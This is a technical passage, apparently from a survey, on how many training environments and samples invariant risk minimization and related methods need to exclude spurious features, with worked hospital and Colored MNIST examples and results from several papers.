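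The required number of environments no longer depends on the number of inputs. For an image with a million pixels but only six spurious hidden factors, the threshold is seven environments. The formula of Arjovsky and colleagues gives ten environments even when the inputs are only three invariant and six spurious features.

### A false invariant feature from two hospitals

The failure below the threshold follows from one fact about normal distributions. If a feature has mean $ym$ and variance $s^2$ given the label, its best coefficient in a logistic model is $2m/s^2$. A combination of spurious features $p^{\mathsf T}z_s$, with $p$ of length 1, has mean $y\,p^{\mathsf T}\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. It therefore looks invariant if

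$$p^{\mathsf T}\mu_e=k\,\sigma_e^2\quad\text{in every training environment, for the same } k.$$

This is one linear equation per environment. If there are no more environments than spurious dimensions and the means are linearly independent, the equations always have a solution with $k>0$.

Suppose two hospitals supply training data with two spurious features, each with unit variance. The features' means for positive cases are $(2,0)$ at the first hospital and $(0,1)$ at the second. Neither feature is stable by itself, since the best coefficients are $(4,0)$ at the first hospital and $(0,2)$ at the second. But projecting the features onto the direction $p=(1,2)/\sqrt5\approx(0.447,\,0.894)$ gives a mean of 0.894 at both. Add an invariant feature with mean 0.5 and unit variance, and let the two classes be equally common. A third hospital, not used in training, has spurious means $(1,-2)$.

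| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious means for positive cases | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −2) |
| Mean of the combination $p^{\mathsf T}z_s$ | 0.894 | 0.894 | −1.342 |
| Its best coefficient | 1.789 | 1.789 | −2.683 |
| Accuracy with the invariant feature only | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Accuracy with the combination only | 81.4% | 81.4% | 9.0% |
| Accuracy with both | 84.7% | 84.7% | 17.7% |

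The predictor that uses both features satisfies the IRM constraint exactly, so its IRMv1 penalty is zero and no penalty weight $\lambda$ can rule the predictor out. Its loss is also lower than the invariant predictor's, so IRM solves its stated problem correctly when it selects this predictor. The two means would still be equal with a million patients per hospital.

### What a third environment changes

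A third training hospital removes this solution unless its spurious means lie on the straight line through $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. For example, if they are $(1,1)$, the combination has a mean of 1.342 there, and its best coefficient differs between hospitals. If they are $(1,\,0.5)$, halfway between the first two hospitals, the mean is again 0.894 and the third hospital does not remove the solution.

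With equal variances, a short argument excludes every other linear representation as well. Write the representation as $Az_c+Bz_s$. If one coefficient vector $w$ is optimal in all environments, then

$$2(A\mu_c+B\mu_e)=(\sigma_c^2AA^{\mathsf T}+\sigma^2BB^{\mathsf T})\,w .$$

The right-hand side is the same in every environment, so $B\mu_e$ is too, and $B$ sends every difference $\mu_e-\mu_1$ to zero. If these differences span all $d_s$ dimensions, which requires at least $d_s+1$ environments, then $B=0$.

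When the variances are unequal, one more environment is needed than the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues suggests. Their proof assumes that a ratio calculated from the means and variances differs between at least two environments, but with exactly $d_s+1$ environments the ratio is always the same.

With only $d_s+1$ environments, IRM can choose a predictor that uses a spurious feature. In an example with two environments, the invariant feature $z_c$ has mean 1 and variance 1 in both, while the single spurious feature $z_s$ has mean 1 and variance 1 in the first and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second. The mixture $2.414\,z_c+z_s$ then has mean 3.414 and variance 6.828 in the first environment, and mean 4.414 and variance 8.828 in the second. The mean is half the variance in both, so the best coefficient on the mixture is 1 in both. The mixture is right 90.4% of the time in the first environment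 and 93.1% in the second, against 84.1% for the invariant feature alone, so IRM would choose it over the invariant predictor. With $d_s+2$ environments, no such mixture exists except in special cases.

A third hospital can also help ERM, but only if it offsets the other two. If the three hospitals are equally large and the third has spurious means $(-2,-1)$, the means average to zero, and ERM gives the spurious features zero weight under squared or logistic loss. If the third hospital's means are instead $(1,1)$, the average is $(1,\,0.67)$, and ERM still relies on the spurious features. IRM no longer does, because the spurious relationships differ in enough directions.

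### How bad the false solution can be

Theorem 5.3 shows that a false invariant feature can outperform the invariant features by itself. When the classes are equally common, it does so if its mean divided by its standard deviation exceeds $\|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c$, the corresponding ratio for the invariant features.

Adding environments weakens the false feature even below the threshold. If the spurious means are perpendicular to each other and have length 3, with unit variances, the best false feature has mean $3/\sqrt E$. A classifier using only this feature is right 98.3% of the time with two environments and 93.3% with four. With nine it is right 84.1% of the time, the same as a classifier using only an invariant feature with mean 1 and unit variance. In the toy examples that Rosenfeld and colleagues plotted, the purely spurious predictor kept its advantage until the number of environments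 was on the order of $d_s-d_c$, where $d_c$ is the number of invariant dimensions.

They also trained IRM on simulated data with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the spurious ones 99.8%. In five runs with up to six environments, IRM generally performed like ERM, including when the spurious correlations reversed at test time. With more than six, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. It occasionally succeeded with exactly six, perhaps because the false solution is then a single point, which the optimiser can fail to reach. Training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were carefully tuned.

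### Non-linear representations

In the linear case, each new environment removes a degree of freedom from the false solutions. A non-linear representation can behave differently in different regions of the input space. The predictor constructed in Theorem 6.1 uses this to look invariant on nearly all the training data.

Take unit variances and draw a ball around each training mean $\mu_e$ and its mirror image $-\mu_e$, in the space of the spurious features. Let the radius be $\sqrt{\epsilon d_s}$ for some $\epsilon>1$. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the invariant features. Outside them it outputs everything, and the predictor coincides with ERM's. The fraction of training data outside the balls is at most

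$$p_\epsilon=\exp\!\big(-d_s\min\{\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2\}/8\big),$$

and the IRM penalty shrinks in proportion to $p_\epsilon^2$, apart from a factor that grows with $d_s$ and the size of the means. With 100 spurious dimensions and $\epsilon=2$, fewer than four training examples in a million lie outside. One would have to collect about 270,000 examples to expect even one on which this predictor differs from the invariant one. With 200 dimensions, the figure is about 70 billion.

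In a new environment, the balls may contain almost no data. In the example with 100 dimensions, their radius is 14.1. If the new mean is at least 19.1 from every centre, each ball contains fewer than one test point in three million, and the predictor behaves like ERM on almost every patient. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, and ERM's classifier worked reasonably well in each training environment, then by the theorem the error rate is above 97.5% minus a small correction.

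Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in the non-linear case. If the training environments covered the whole range of possible environments, the false predictor's failures would show up in training, but the researchers expect that ERM would then do well too.

The theorem shows that a bad, nearly optimal predictor exists, but not that gradient descent finds it, and there is no obvious reason why a network would learn balls of this kind. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, also point out that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can memorise them. A pneumonia model can pass the IRM test by recognising the hospital because of the same weakness. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against any general guarantee for deep networks, but a weaker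 argument against IRM on overlapping data.

### Choosing among measured variables

A learner that can only keep or drop whole variables cannot construct the false feature in the two-hospital example, because that feature combines two variables. Keeping the first spurious variable gives coefficients of 4 and 0 at the two hospitals, keeping the second gives 0 and 2, and keeping both gives $(4,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The coefficients differ between hospitals in every case, so two environments are enough to reject both spurious variables.

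*What Environment Invariance Identifies* compares sets of variables in this way, which leaves far fewer candidates than the linear combinations that IRM allows. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) tested variable selection on simulated data with ten predictors and two to ten environments of 50 samples each. Invariance-based methods found the exact invariant set more often when there were more environments and when the environments differed more. All of these methods improved substantially with 200 samples per environment.

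This result is encouraging for a table of laboratory values if the invariant and spurious information are in separate columns. It does not help with X-rays, where no single pixel is an invariant feature.

### Iterative feature matching

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) kept the linear mixture but changed the assumption about the spurious features. Previously, these features were uncorrelated and had equal variances given the label. Now their covariance matrix given the label is randomly perturbed in each environment. At test time, the spurious means have the opposite sign.

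ERM and IRM can still fail despite this extra variation. For ERM, Chen and colleagues construct cases with $E\le d_s$ in which any linear classifier that exceeds a certain accuracy in every training environment is wrong at least half the time in every test environment. This accuracy threshold can be only slightly above 50% when there are far more spurious features than invariant ones.

For IRM, a false invariant feature provably exists when the number of environments $E$ is at most the number of spurious features $d_s$ and the spurious features' mean vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent. A combination $u$ of spurious features has the same optimal coefficient in every environment if $u^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_s^e u=u^{\mathsf T}\mu_e$ for each $e$, where $\Sigma_s^e$ is the covariance matrix of the spurious features. Each equation describes an ellipsoid through the origin. In general such surfaces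 meet in an even number of points, so they must also meet at a point other than the origin, which gives the false feature.

Iterative feature matching avoids this by comparing covariances, which hold more information than a single optimal coefficient. The algorithm first divides the training environments into separate groups and then works in rounds:

1. In the first round, it looks for directions in the input space along which the features have the same covariance, given the label, in every environment of the first group. It keeps as many directions as possible, so that it loses no invariant ones.
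2. It projects all the data onto those directions.
3. It repeats the search within the remaining directions, using the next group of environments.
4. When only as many directions remain as there are invariant features, it fits an ordinary classifier by ERM.

The invariant features pass every round because their distribution given the label never changes, while spurious features pass only if their distributions happen to match. The central lemma shows that a set of $k$ spurious directions is very unlikely to match across more than roughly $d_s/k$ environments, ignoring logarithmic factors. A small group of environments is therefore enough to eliminate about half of the spurious dimensions. If there are 64 to begin with, successive rounds leave at most 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2, and a final round removes the rest.

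Each round needs new environments because the directions kept in the previous round were selected to match in the old environments. Chen and colleagues give the total number of environments as order $\log d_s$. This omits the logarithmic factors within each round, and the theorem gives no explicit constants, so a researcher can't use it to determine whether six rounds take 20 hospitals or 200.

A simulation with three invariant and 32 spurious dimensions used 3 to 15 environments with 1,000 samples each. Iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy. Both it and CORAL, an established method that also matches means and covariances, needed far fewer environments than ERM or IRM.

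The guarantee requires the distribution of the invariant features given the label to be the same in every environment, whereas IRM requires only that the label's dependence on those features be stable. If one hospital sees more severe pneumonia than another, the appearance of lung opacity among pneumonia patients will differ between them, and a matching method may discard that feature. Arjovsky and colleagues make a similar point about Colored MNIST, where matching features would fail if the mix of digits changed. The algorithm also requires the number of invariant dimensions in advance.

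### Recovering the invariant subspace directly

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) uses the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues but replaces IRM's difficult optimisation with standard linear algebra, in two versions called ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov.

ISR-Mean averages the inputs of the positive cases in each environment. The invariant features contribute the same amount to every average, so the averages differ only because of the spurious features. The algorithm uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the averages vary, discards those directions, and fits an ERM classifier to what remains. Its guarantee requires $d_s+1$ environments and no condition on the variances.

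In the two-hospital example, the means differ by $(2,-1)$. ISR-Mean removes that direction and keeps the one perpendicular to it, which is the false feature $(0.447,\,0.894)$. A third hospital with means $(1,1)$ adds a second difference, and ISR-Mean then removes both spurious dimensions.

ISR-Cov uses covariances. Let $B$ now be the matrix that mixes the spurious features into the inputs. Subtracting the covariance of positive cases in one environment from that in another cancels the invariant part and leaves

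$$(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)\,BB^{\mathsf T}.$$

The directions in which this matrix is zero are the invariant ones. Two environments are enough for any number of spurious dimensions if the environments' variances differ. In the example the variances are equal, so the matrix is zero and the method cannot identify the spurious dimensions. If the second hospital's variance were 2, ISR-Cov would find both of them. IRM would still fail, because the mean along the direction $(1,4)/\sqrt{17}$ is 0.485 at the first hospital and 0.970 at the second, in proportion to the variances.

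This efficiency depends on assuming that a single number scales the variance of every spurious feature. Chen and colleagues found a similar algorithm that needs a constant number of environments under their own model, but they described it as extremely brittle. With finite samples, noise can also hide a small difference in variance, so Wang and colleagues used a version that combines results from several pairs of environments.

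On simulated data with five invariant and five spurious dimensions and 10,000 samples per environment, ISR-Mean matched the optimal invariant predictor with six or more environments, as the theorem predicts. ISR-Cov did so with two environments whose variances differed. IRM needed more environments than either method.

They also applied both methods to features from trained neural networks, where the assumptions do not hold exactly. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. The two types of background served as environments, so the environment label was the spurious feature itself, which is much more informative than a label such as the name of a hospital. With features from an ERM network, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 62.9% to 76.1% with ISR-Mean and 82.5% with ISR-Cov. With features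 from CLIP, a large pretrained model, ISR-Mean did better, raising accuracy from 53.0% to 71.8%, while ISR-Cov raised it only to 55.8%.

Having more classes can reduce the number of environments needed. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) shows that with $k$ classes, $\lceil d_s/k\rceil+1$ environments are enough if the spurious means of different classes vary independently. For 50 spurious dimensions, this is 26 environments with two classes and six with ten. The binary model has a higher threshold of 51 because its two classes have exactly opposite means, so the second class adds no information about the spurious directions.

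### Randomly drawn environments

For $d$ features, the guarantee of Parulekar and colleagues for randomly drawn environments requires of the order of

$$\frac{d^4+\log(1/\delta)}{\delta'}$$

training environments. Here $\delta'$ limits the probability that a newly drawn environment breaks an approximate invariance found in training, and $\delta$ is the probability that the training environments are too unrepresentative for this limit to hold.

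The proof treats environments as examples in an ordinary classification problem. For a fixed classifier, each representation sorts environments into those where its slope is close to zero and those where it is not. The VC dimension of this family of sorting rules, which is the largest number of environments the family can sort in every possible way, is at most of order $d^4$. The formula follows from this bound by a standard learning theorem. With ten features and $\delta'=0.1$, the leading term is 100,000 environments. If the environments differ only because someone sets the values of $k$ particular variables, $d^4$ becomes $k^4$, and for two variables the leading term is 160.

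A guarantee for every possible environment could require far more training environments. In an example from the same paper, twenty variables form a chain that ends in the outcome. The first variable always equals 1. In each environment, each later variable either copies its predecessor or, with probability one half, becomes 0. Unless every link copies, the last variable is 0 and the first appears to have no effect on the outcome. All links copy in only one environment in 524,288, and until that environment appears in the training data, the first variable looks invariant. The probabilistic guarantee allows this error because it is equally unlikely to show up in the next environment.

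In practice, far fewer environments may suffice. Parulekar and colleagues simulated a system of seven variables with 3 to 20 training environments and 200,000 samples in each. Most representations that were approximately invariant in training remained so in most new environments, whereas ERM's solution almost never did. Kamath and colleagues prove that two environments almost always suffice for exact invariance if the data distribution varies smoothly enough with the environment's parameters. That result does not cover the chain, because the chain's links switch abruptly between copying and zero.

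### When IRM beats ERM

Ahuja and colleagues' theorem in favour of IRM is compatible with the linear failures that Rosenfeld and colleagues prove, because the two results cover different numbers of environments. The theorem assumes enough environments to rule out every false solution far from the target, whereas the failures occur when there are no more environments than spurious dimensions. With data from five hospitals, each treated as one environment, IRM can therefore handle at most four spurious dimensions, and nobody knows how many spurious dimensions a collection of X-rays contains.

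The threshold also helps explain why IRM succeeds on Colored MNIST, which has two environments and one spurious dimension, colour. The explanation is incomplete because colour and shape are binary rather than normally distributed, and because meeting the threshold does not guarantee success.

Kamath and colleagues demonstrated this with a version of Colored MNIST that reduces each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. With the original 25% label noise, the linear form of IRM that underlies IRMv1 finds the shape predictor. They then reduced the noise to 10% and let colour disagree with the label 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. In the test environment, colour disagreed 90% of the time. These are the squared losses with unlimited data:

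| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with an unrestricted classifier | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Linear IRM does worse than ERM at test time because it finds a mixture of shape and colour whose slope is zero in both training environments. Adding more environments of the same kind would not rule out this mixture. In this problem, the slope is a linear function of the rate at which colour disagrees with the label, so a slope that is zero at two different rates is zero at every rate.

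The amount of label noise determines whether such a mixture exists. Let the prediction be $a$ when shape and colour both indicate the positive class, and $b$ when only shape does, with opposite signs for the negative class. If shape is wrong at rate $\alpha$, a mixture with zero slope everywhere must satisfy

$$a+b=\frac{1}{1-2\alpha},\qquad a^2+b^2=1 .$$

These equations have a solution only if $\alpha$ is at most about 14.6%. At 10% noise they give $a=0.956$ and $b=0.294$, the predictor that Kamath and colleagues found. At the 25% noise that Arjovsky and colleagues chose, there is no solution, and two environments are enough.

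## Theorems on how different the environments must be

Two environments are enough for Colored MNIST partly because colour agrees with the label at clearly different rates, 90% and 80%. If the rates were 90% and 89%, two environments would provide far less evidence against colour. The table shows how many images each environment must contain for the standard error of the estimated difference between the rates to be as small as the difference itself.

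| Colour agrees with the label | Difference | Images per environment |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 30 points | 4 |
| 90% and 80% | 10 points | 25 |
| 90% and 89% | 1 point | 1,879 |
| 90% and 90% | None | No number is enough |

Halving a small difference roughly quadruples the data required. The theorems on environment diversity extend this inverse-square rule to many features at once.

### The separation parameter

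Zhou and colleagues measure diversity with a separation parameter, $\gamma$. Take all patients with the same invariant features $x$, and average spurious feature $j$ among them in each environment. Let $\Delta_j(x)$ be the gap between the highest and the lowest of these averages. Then

$$\gamma=\Big(\mathbb E\big[\max_j \Delta_j(X_{\text{inv}})^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}.$$

In their main model, each spurious feature is the outcome multiplied by a slope, plus noise, and only the slopes depend on the environment. With their scaling, $\gamma$ is the most that any one feature's slope differs between two environments. For example, a laboratory value that rises by 1 per unit of the outcome at one hospital and by 0.8 at another gives $\gamma=0.2$. If every slope is the same in all environments, $\gamma$ is zero and no amount of data identifies the invariant features.

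A large $\gamma$ is not sufficient, because it considers one feature at a time. Suppose two spurious features have slopes $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,2)$ at three hospitals. Then $\gamma=2$, but the first feature minus the second has a slope of 1 at all three hospitals and looks invariant. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a directional condition. With $m^e$ for the vector of slopes in environment $e$, they define

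$$\mathcal F=\sum_{e<e'}(m^e-m^{e'})(m^e-m^{e'})^{\mathsf T}$$

and require its smallest eigenvalue to be at least a fixed multiple of $\gamma^2$. This eigenvalue measures how much the environments vary the spurious direction that they vary least, and in the three-hospital example it is zero. With $d$ features and $k$ invariant dimensions, the condition takes at least $d-k+1$ environments, the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because the differences must again span every spurious dimension. Diversity is a further requirement and does not replace the count.

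IRMv1 can fail to reject even a single spurious feature whose slope differs greatly between environments. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ with coefficient 1, and $X_2$ is $Y$ multiplied by a slope $s$, plus noise. With the variances in the example, the best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ alone is $s/(s^2+1)$. This is 0.4 for a slope of 0.5 and also for a slope of 2, although $\gamma$ is about 1.06. Apart from the zero predictor, $X_1$ and $0.4X_2$ are the only linear predictors with zero IRMv1 penalty in both environments. Their squared errors, averaged over the two environments, are also equal, at 0.5, so IRMv1 has no basis for choosing $X_1$. In a new environment with a slope of $-1$, the mean squared error of $0.4X_2$ would be 2.12. A method that also compared the spread of the errors could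 reject $X_2$, since its error variance is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other.

### The transition in sample size

The $1/n$ rate of Zhou and colleagues for locating the invariant subspace also depends on the dimensions and the number of environments. With $n$ samples in each of $E$ sufficiently diverse environments, the best achievable squared error is of order

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{nE}.$$

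The numerator is the number of ways the estimate can be wrong, since each of the $k$ invariant directions can tilt towards each of the $d-k$ spurious ones. The result is about the best possible estimator, not IRM specifically. It also assumes that the measure of invariance worsens quadratically with distance from the true subspace, which is much of what diverse environments are supposed to ensure.

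In the model with slopes, they make the role of $\gamma$ explicit. The critical sample size per environment is

$$n^*=C_0\,\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2},$$

where $C_0$ depends on the noise and the covariances. Below half of $n^*$, the worst-case error of every estimator stays above a fixed constant. Above twice $n^*$, some estimator has a squared error of order $k(d-k)/(nE\gamma^2)$.

For 20 features and five invariant dimensions, $k(d-k)$ is 75. With three environments, the formula gives $25C_0$ samples per environment when $\gamma=1$ and $625C_0$ when $\gamma=0.2$, where $C_0$ is unknown. These numbers illustrate only the scaling, because the directional condition requires at least 16 environments here. With 16, the formula gives about $5C_0$ samples per environment when $\gamma=1$ and $117C_0$ when $\gamma=0.2$.

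The total number of samples, $n^*E$, does not depend on the number of environments. In this formula, spreading the same patients over more hospitals therefore does not reduce the number of samples needed unless the additional hospitals increase the diversity. Doubling $\gamma$ cuts the total to a quarter.

### Experiments with more and less diversity

Zhou and colleagues tested these predictions on simulated data, mostly with four environments and 20 features, four of which were invariant. They scored methods by the share of selected features that were invariant. Increasing $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised this share from 20%, the level expected from random selection, to 100%. Increasing the sample size from 200 to 2,000 raised it from 70% to 100%, and a tenfold increase in the signal-to-noise ratio raised it from 75% to 93%. The full directional condition requires more than four environments,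 but the methods had to choose only among separate features, not all their combinations.

They also trained networks on three image collections. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the label and sex as the spurious feature. These are the accuracies on the worst-performing group of images:

| Data | ERM, low diversity | IRM, low diversity | ERM, high diversity | IRM, high diversity |
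|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54% | 61% | 76% | 84% |
| CelebA | 76% | 82% | 89% | 90% |
| Waterbirds | 68% | 74% | 84% | 86% |

These results are weaker evidence for the theory than the simulations are. In CelebA and Waterbirds, "high diversity" meant reducing the spurious bias shared by the environments from 0.9 to zero, which helps any method, and ERM gained more than IRM. In Colored MNIST, the low setting is $\gamma=0$, so there was no difference between environments for IRM to use. Its seven-point lead there must have another cause, perhaps that the penalty acts as ordinary regularisation. In the high setting, the rates at which colour agrees with the label differ by 80 points between the two environments. If the environments are equally large, colour agrees with the label in 40% to 60% of the pooled images, so it is of little use to ERM.

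With $\gamma=0.4$ and 500 training images, accuracy on the shifted test data was 72% for IRM, 69% for ERM and 82% for a network trained on grey images. With 2,000 images, it was 91%, 90% and 93%. More data thus brought both IRM and ERM close to the grey-image network. That network's 93% accuracy also shows that this version has much less label noise than the original 25%, which makes both methods more likely to rely on shape.

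Zhou and colleagues estimate diversity from data by computing how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments, then taking the median over features. The median can be close to zero when only a minority of features are spurious, even if those features' correlations with the label vary greatly.

### When the data suffice but the search does not

The estimator that achieves these error rates may be impossible to compute in practice. Zhou and colleagues construct cases with a single invariant direction in which an exhaustive search succeeds with polynomially many samples in the problem size. The search takes exponential time because it must score a fine grid of directions in all $d$ dimensions.

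To argue that no fast algorithm can do the same, Zhou and colleagues assume there is a source of labelled data in which the outcome depends on the inputs only through one hidden direction that involves few variables. They also assume that the data contain enough information to find this direction, but that no polynomial-time algorithm can find it. They draw samples from this source in every environment and add one spurious feature whose slope differs between environments. An algorithm that found the invariant direction in polynomial time would also find the hidden one, contradicting the assumption. The construction needs only two environments.

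The assumption resembles established conjectures, such as the difficulty of finding a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network, but Zhou and colleagues do not derive it from them. The construction also shows little about spurious correlations, because the added feature is easy to detect. The hard part is finding the hidden direction, which would be just as hard with data from one hospital.

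Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) show in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that requiring invariance makes the problem computationally hard even with unlimited data. When the exact covariances in two environments are known, ERM only requires solving a system of linear equations. But deciding whether any set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. The proof translates logical formulas into pairs of covariance matrices, so that an invariant set exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula.

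The problem remains computationally hard even when the invariant set is identifiable and every non-invariant set gives clearly different predictions in the two environments. Greater diversity therefore lowers the number of samples needed but does not remove the computational difficulty. Gu and colleagues also propose a penalised regression with an adjustable amount of computation. It equals ERM when the penalty is zero and, if the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure, reaches the invariant solution when the penalty is large.

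Both results describe the worst case, and the barrier hardly matters when there are few variables. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, which a computer can check one by one, whereas 50 have about $10^{15}$. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, choosing four of 20 features meant comparing 4,845 subsets. On the hardest simulated cases, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer samples than the best fast method to reach the same accuracy, so with few variables, more computing can replace a good deal of data.

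### Samples per environment against number of environments

ERM has its own trade-off between the two quantities. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a requirement for the number of samples $N$ in each environment:

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\chi}{2\epsilon^2E}+\frac{\kappa\,d_{\text{vc}}}{\epsilon\,m}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the tolerated excess loss compared with the best classifier for each environment, and $\chi$ depends on the largest possible loss and the required confidence. In the second term, $d_{\text{vc}}$ is the VC dimension of the classifiers, $m$ measures how clearly the inputs determine the label, and $\kappa$ is a logarithmic factor. The first term is inversely proportional to the number of environments, but the second sets a minimum that adding environments does not lower.

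The formula leaves out a positive term from the exact solution, so satisfying it does not quite bring the bound down to $\epsilon$. With the constants that Zheng uses for illustration and $\epsilon=0.1$, the difference is about a factor of two for small numbers of environments:

| Environments | Samples per environment, Zheng's formula | Samples per environment, exact solution | Total, exact solution |
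|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 971 | 1,941 | 1,941 |
| 5 | 234 | 463 | 2,315 |
| 20 | 96 | 178 | 3,560 |
| Unlimited | 50 | 50 | Unlimited |

A more serious gap in the proof is its assumption that one classifier fitted to the pooled data has an average training loss no higher than that of separate classifiers fitted to each environment. Generally, the separate classifiers have the lower loss. If a feature agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other, separate classifiers are wrong 10% of the time, while a single classifier based on that feature is wrong half the time. The excess error is 40 percentage points, even though the bound goes to zero as the number of samples increases. The requirement is therefore credible only when roughly the same classifier is best in every training environment.

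Colored MNIST meets this condition, because the colour rule is best in both training environments and ERM fails only at test time. To account for such failures, Zheng's bound for new environments adds a term, $\lambda^*$, that measures the distance between the training and test distributions. Adding samples or training environments does not make this term vanish, and it cannot be computed without data from the test environment. In Colored MNIST, where the true distributions are known, the first half of the term alone adds 1.6 to the bound, although the error rate cannot exceed 1. The sample requirement therefore shows when ERM has learned its training environments, but not whether what it has learned will transfer. Zheng reports no experiments.

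Methods that look for invariance also need a minimum number of samples in each environment. For their estimator, environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), Fan and colleagues prove that under favourable conditions the distance from the true coefficients is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{nE}}+\frac{p}{n},$$

where $p$ is the number of variables. The first term is the usual error of a regression on all $nE$ samples. The second does not shrink as environments are added, and it dominates once $E$ exceeds $n/p$. With 20 variables and 200 patients per hospital, this happens beyond ten hospitals.

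### Selecting measured variables

EILLS has the same target as IRM in a linear model but is a different estimator. In each environment, IRMv1 penalises only the slope of the loss as the whole prediction is rescaled, while EILLS penalises the correlation between the prediction error and each selected variable. Because of these additional constraints, two environments can be enough for any number of variables, provided that every set containing a variable that is spurious in the pooled data has different best coefficients in at least two environments.

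The weight on the EILLS penalty must exceed a threshold that compares the size of the spurious relationship with its variation. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, when the product of the slopes $s_1$ and $s_2$ is not close to 1, this threshold is of order

$$\frac{(s_1+s_2)^2}{(s_1-s_2)^2}.$$

For slopes of 0.5 and 0.3 the ratio is 16, and for 0.5 and 0.49 it is about 9,800. The error bound is proportional to the weight, so for a fixed error the number of samples can grow with the fourth power of $1/(s_1-s_2)$. This growth is steeper than the inverse-square rule of Zhou and colleagues, but it is only an upper bound. The numerator also matters. A feature that agrees with the label 51% of the time in one environment and 53% in the other is hard to identify as spurious, but using it does little harm. Fan and colleagues show that the coefficients can therefore be accurate before there are enough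 data to eliminate every weak spurious variable.

*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* describes another alternative to IRM, which assigns a probability to every candidate set of variables. The probability left on wrong sets shrinks at least as fast as

$$R\,e^{-c\,nE\mu},$$

apart from a constant factor. Here $c$ is a constant below 1, and $\mu$ measures how far the label's distribution in each environment differs from the pooled one, for the wrong set that is hardest to reject. If all sets of $p$ variables are equally likely beforehand, $R$ is about $2^p$. For colour as the only feature, $\mu$ is 0.063 with agreement rates of 90% and 60%, 0.010 with 90% and 80%, and 0.00013 with 90% and 89%. If the hardest wrong set among 20 variables had these values, the exponential would begin to outweigh $R$ at totals of about 220, 1,390 and 104,000 samples, taking $c$ as 1. Only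 the total $nE$ appears in the formula, but each environment must still be large enough for the bias in its own estimates to stay below $\mu$.

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* studies a third estimator, which tests sets of variables for invariance and returns the smallest set that passes. Its guarantee requires the environments to differ in two ways. Some environment must change how the label's effects arise, or the method will accept those effects as invariant. The environments must also shift each direct cause, or the method may accept a set that lacks one. The margin in the guarantee is a squared difference between environments. In the best case, the required number of samples is inversely proportional to this margin, so it again grows as the inverse square of the difference. When the conditional distributions are harder to estimate, the number grows faster as the difference shrinks.

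In simulations with 1,000 variables, four direct causes and five environments, the method recovered the exact set of causes in none of eight runs with a sample size of 250 and in three of eight with 2,000. The baseline, a linear version of IRMv1, selected no true cause at any sample size, but it is a prediction method and the simulated relationships were non-linear. A more cautious version of the method, which keeps only variables found in every accepted set, scored 0.41 for overlap with the true set when the environments shifted all the causes. The score fell to 0.15 when the shifts were weak and to 0.03 when the environments did not shift all the causes.

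Very large differences between environments reduce the overlap in patients' features that a test of invariance needs. Under strong shifts, one standard test rejected the true set of causes in 97% to 100% of simulations, although its nominal error rate was 5%. The best available design still rejected it in 6% to 9%. Environments are therefore most informative when the spurious relationships differ strongly but the features still overlap.

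## Why the practical IRM penalty fails with few samples and large networks

The lowest error rates in the diversity theorems apply to ideal estimators, but IRM users usually train a neural network with IRMv1, which penalises the squared slope of the loss in each environment. With few samples, the noise in the estimated slope can exceed the true slope. If the network is large, training can also push the estimated slope to zero while the predictions still depend on spurious features.

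### Noise in a squared slope

Let $g$ be the true slope in one environment and $s^2$ the variance of the slopes that single examples contribute. The average slope $\hat g$ of $n$ examples has mean $g$ and variance $s^2/n$, so

$$\mathbb E[\hat g^2]=g^2+\frac{s^2}{n}.$$

With $s=1$ and $n=50$, the excess $s^2/n$ is 0.02. So a predictor that uses a spurious feature and has a true penalty of 0.005 has an average measured penalty of 0.025, compared with 0.020 for an invariant predictor with the same $s$. The excess is the same for both, so it does not by itself change which penalty is lower, but each measured penalty also varies by about 0.03 from sample to sample. If the two errors are independent and roughly normal, the spurious predictor has the lower measured penalty in 46% of samples. With 1,000 examples, this still happens in 11% of samples.

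Multiplying independent slopes removes the excess, as in the pairing estimator of Ahuja and colleagues. A simple version splits the examples into two random halves and multiplies their average slopes, which gives $g^2$ on average. The variance of the product is

$$\frac{4g^2s^2}{n}+\frac{4s^4}{n^2}.$$

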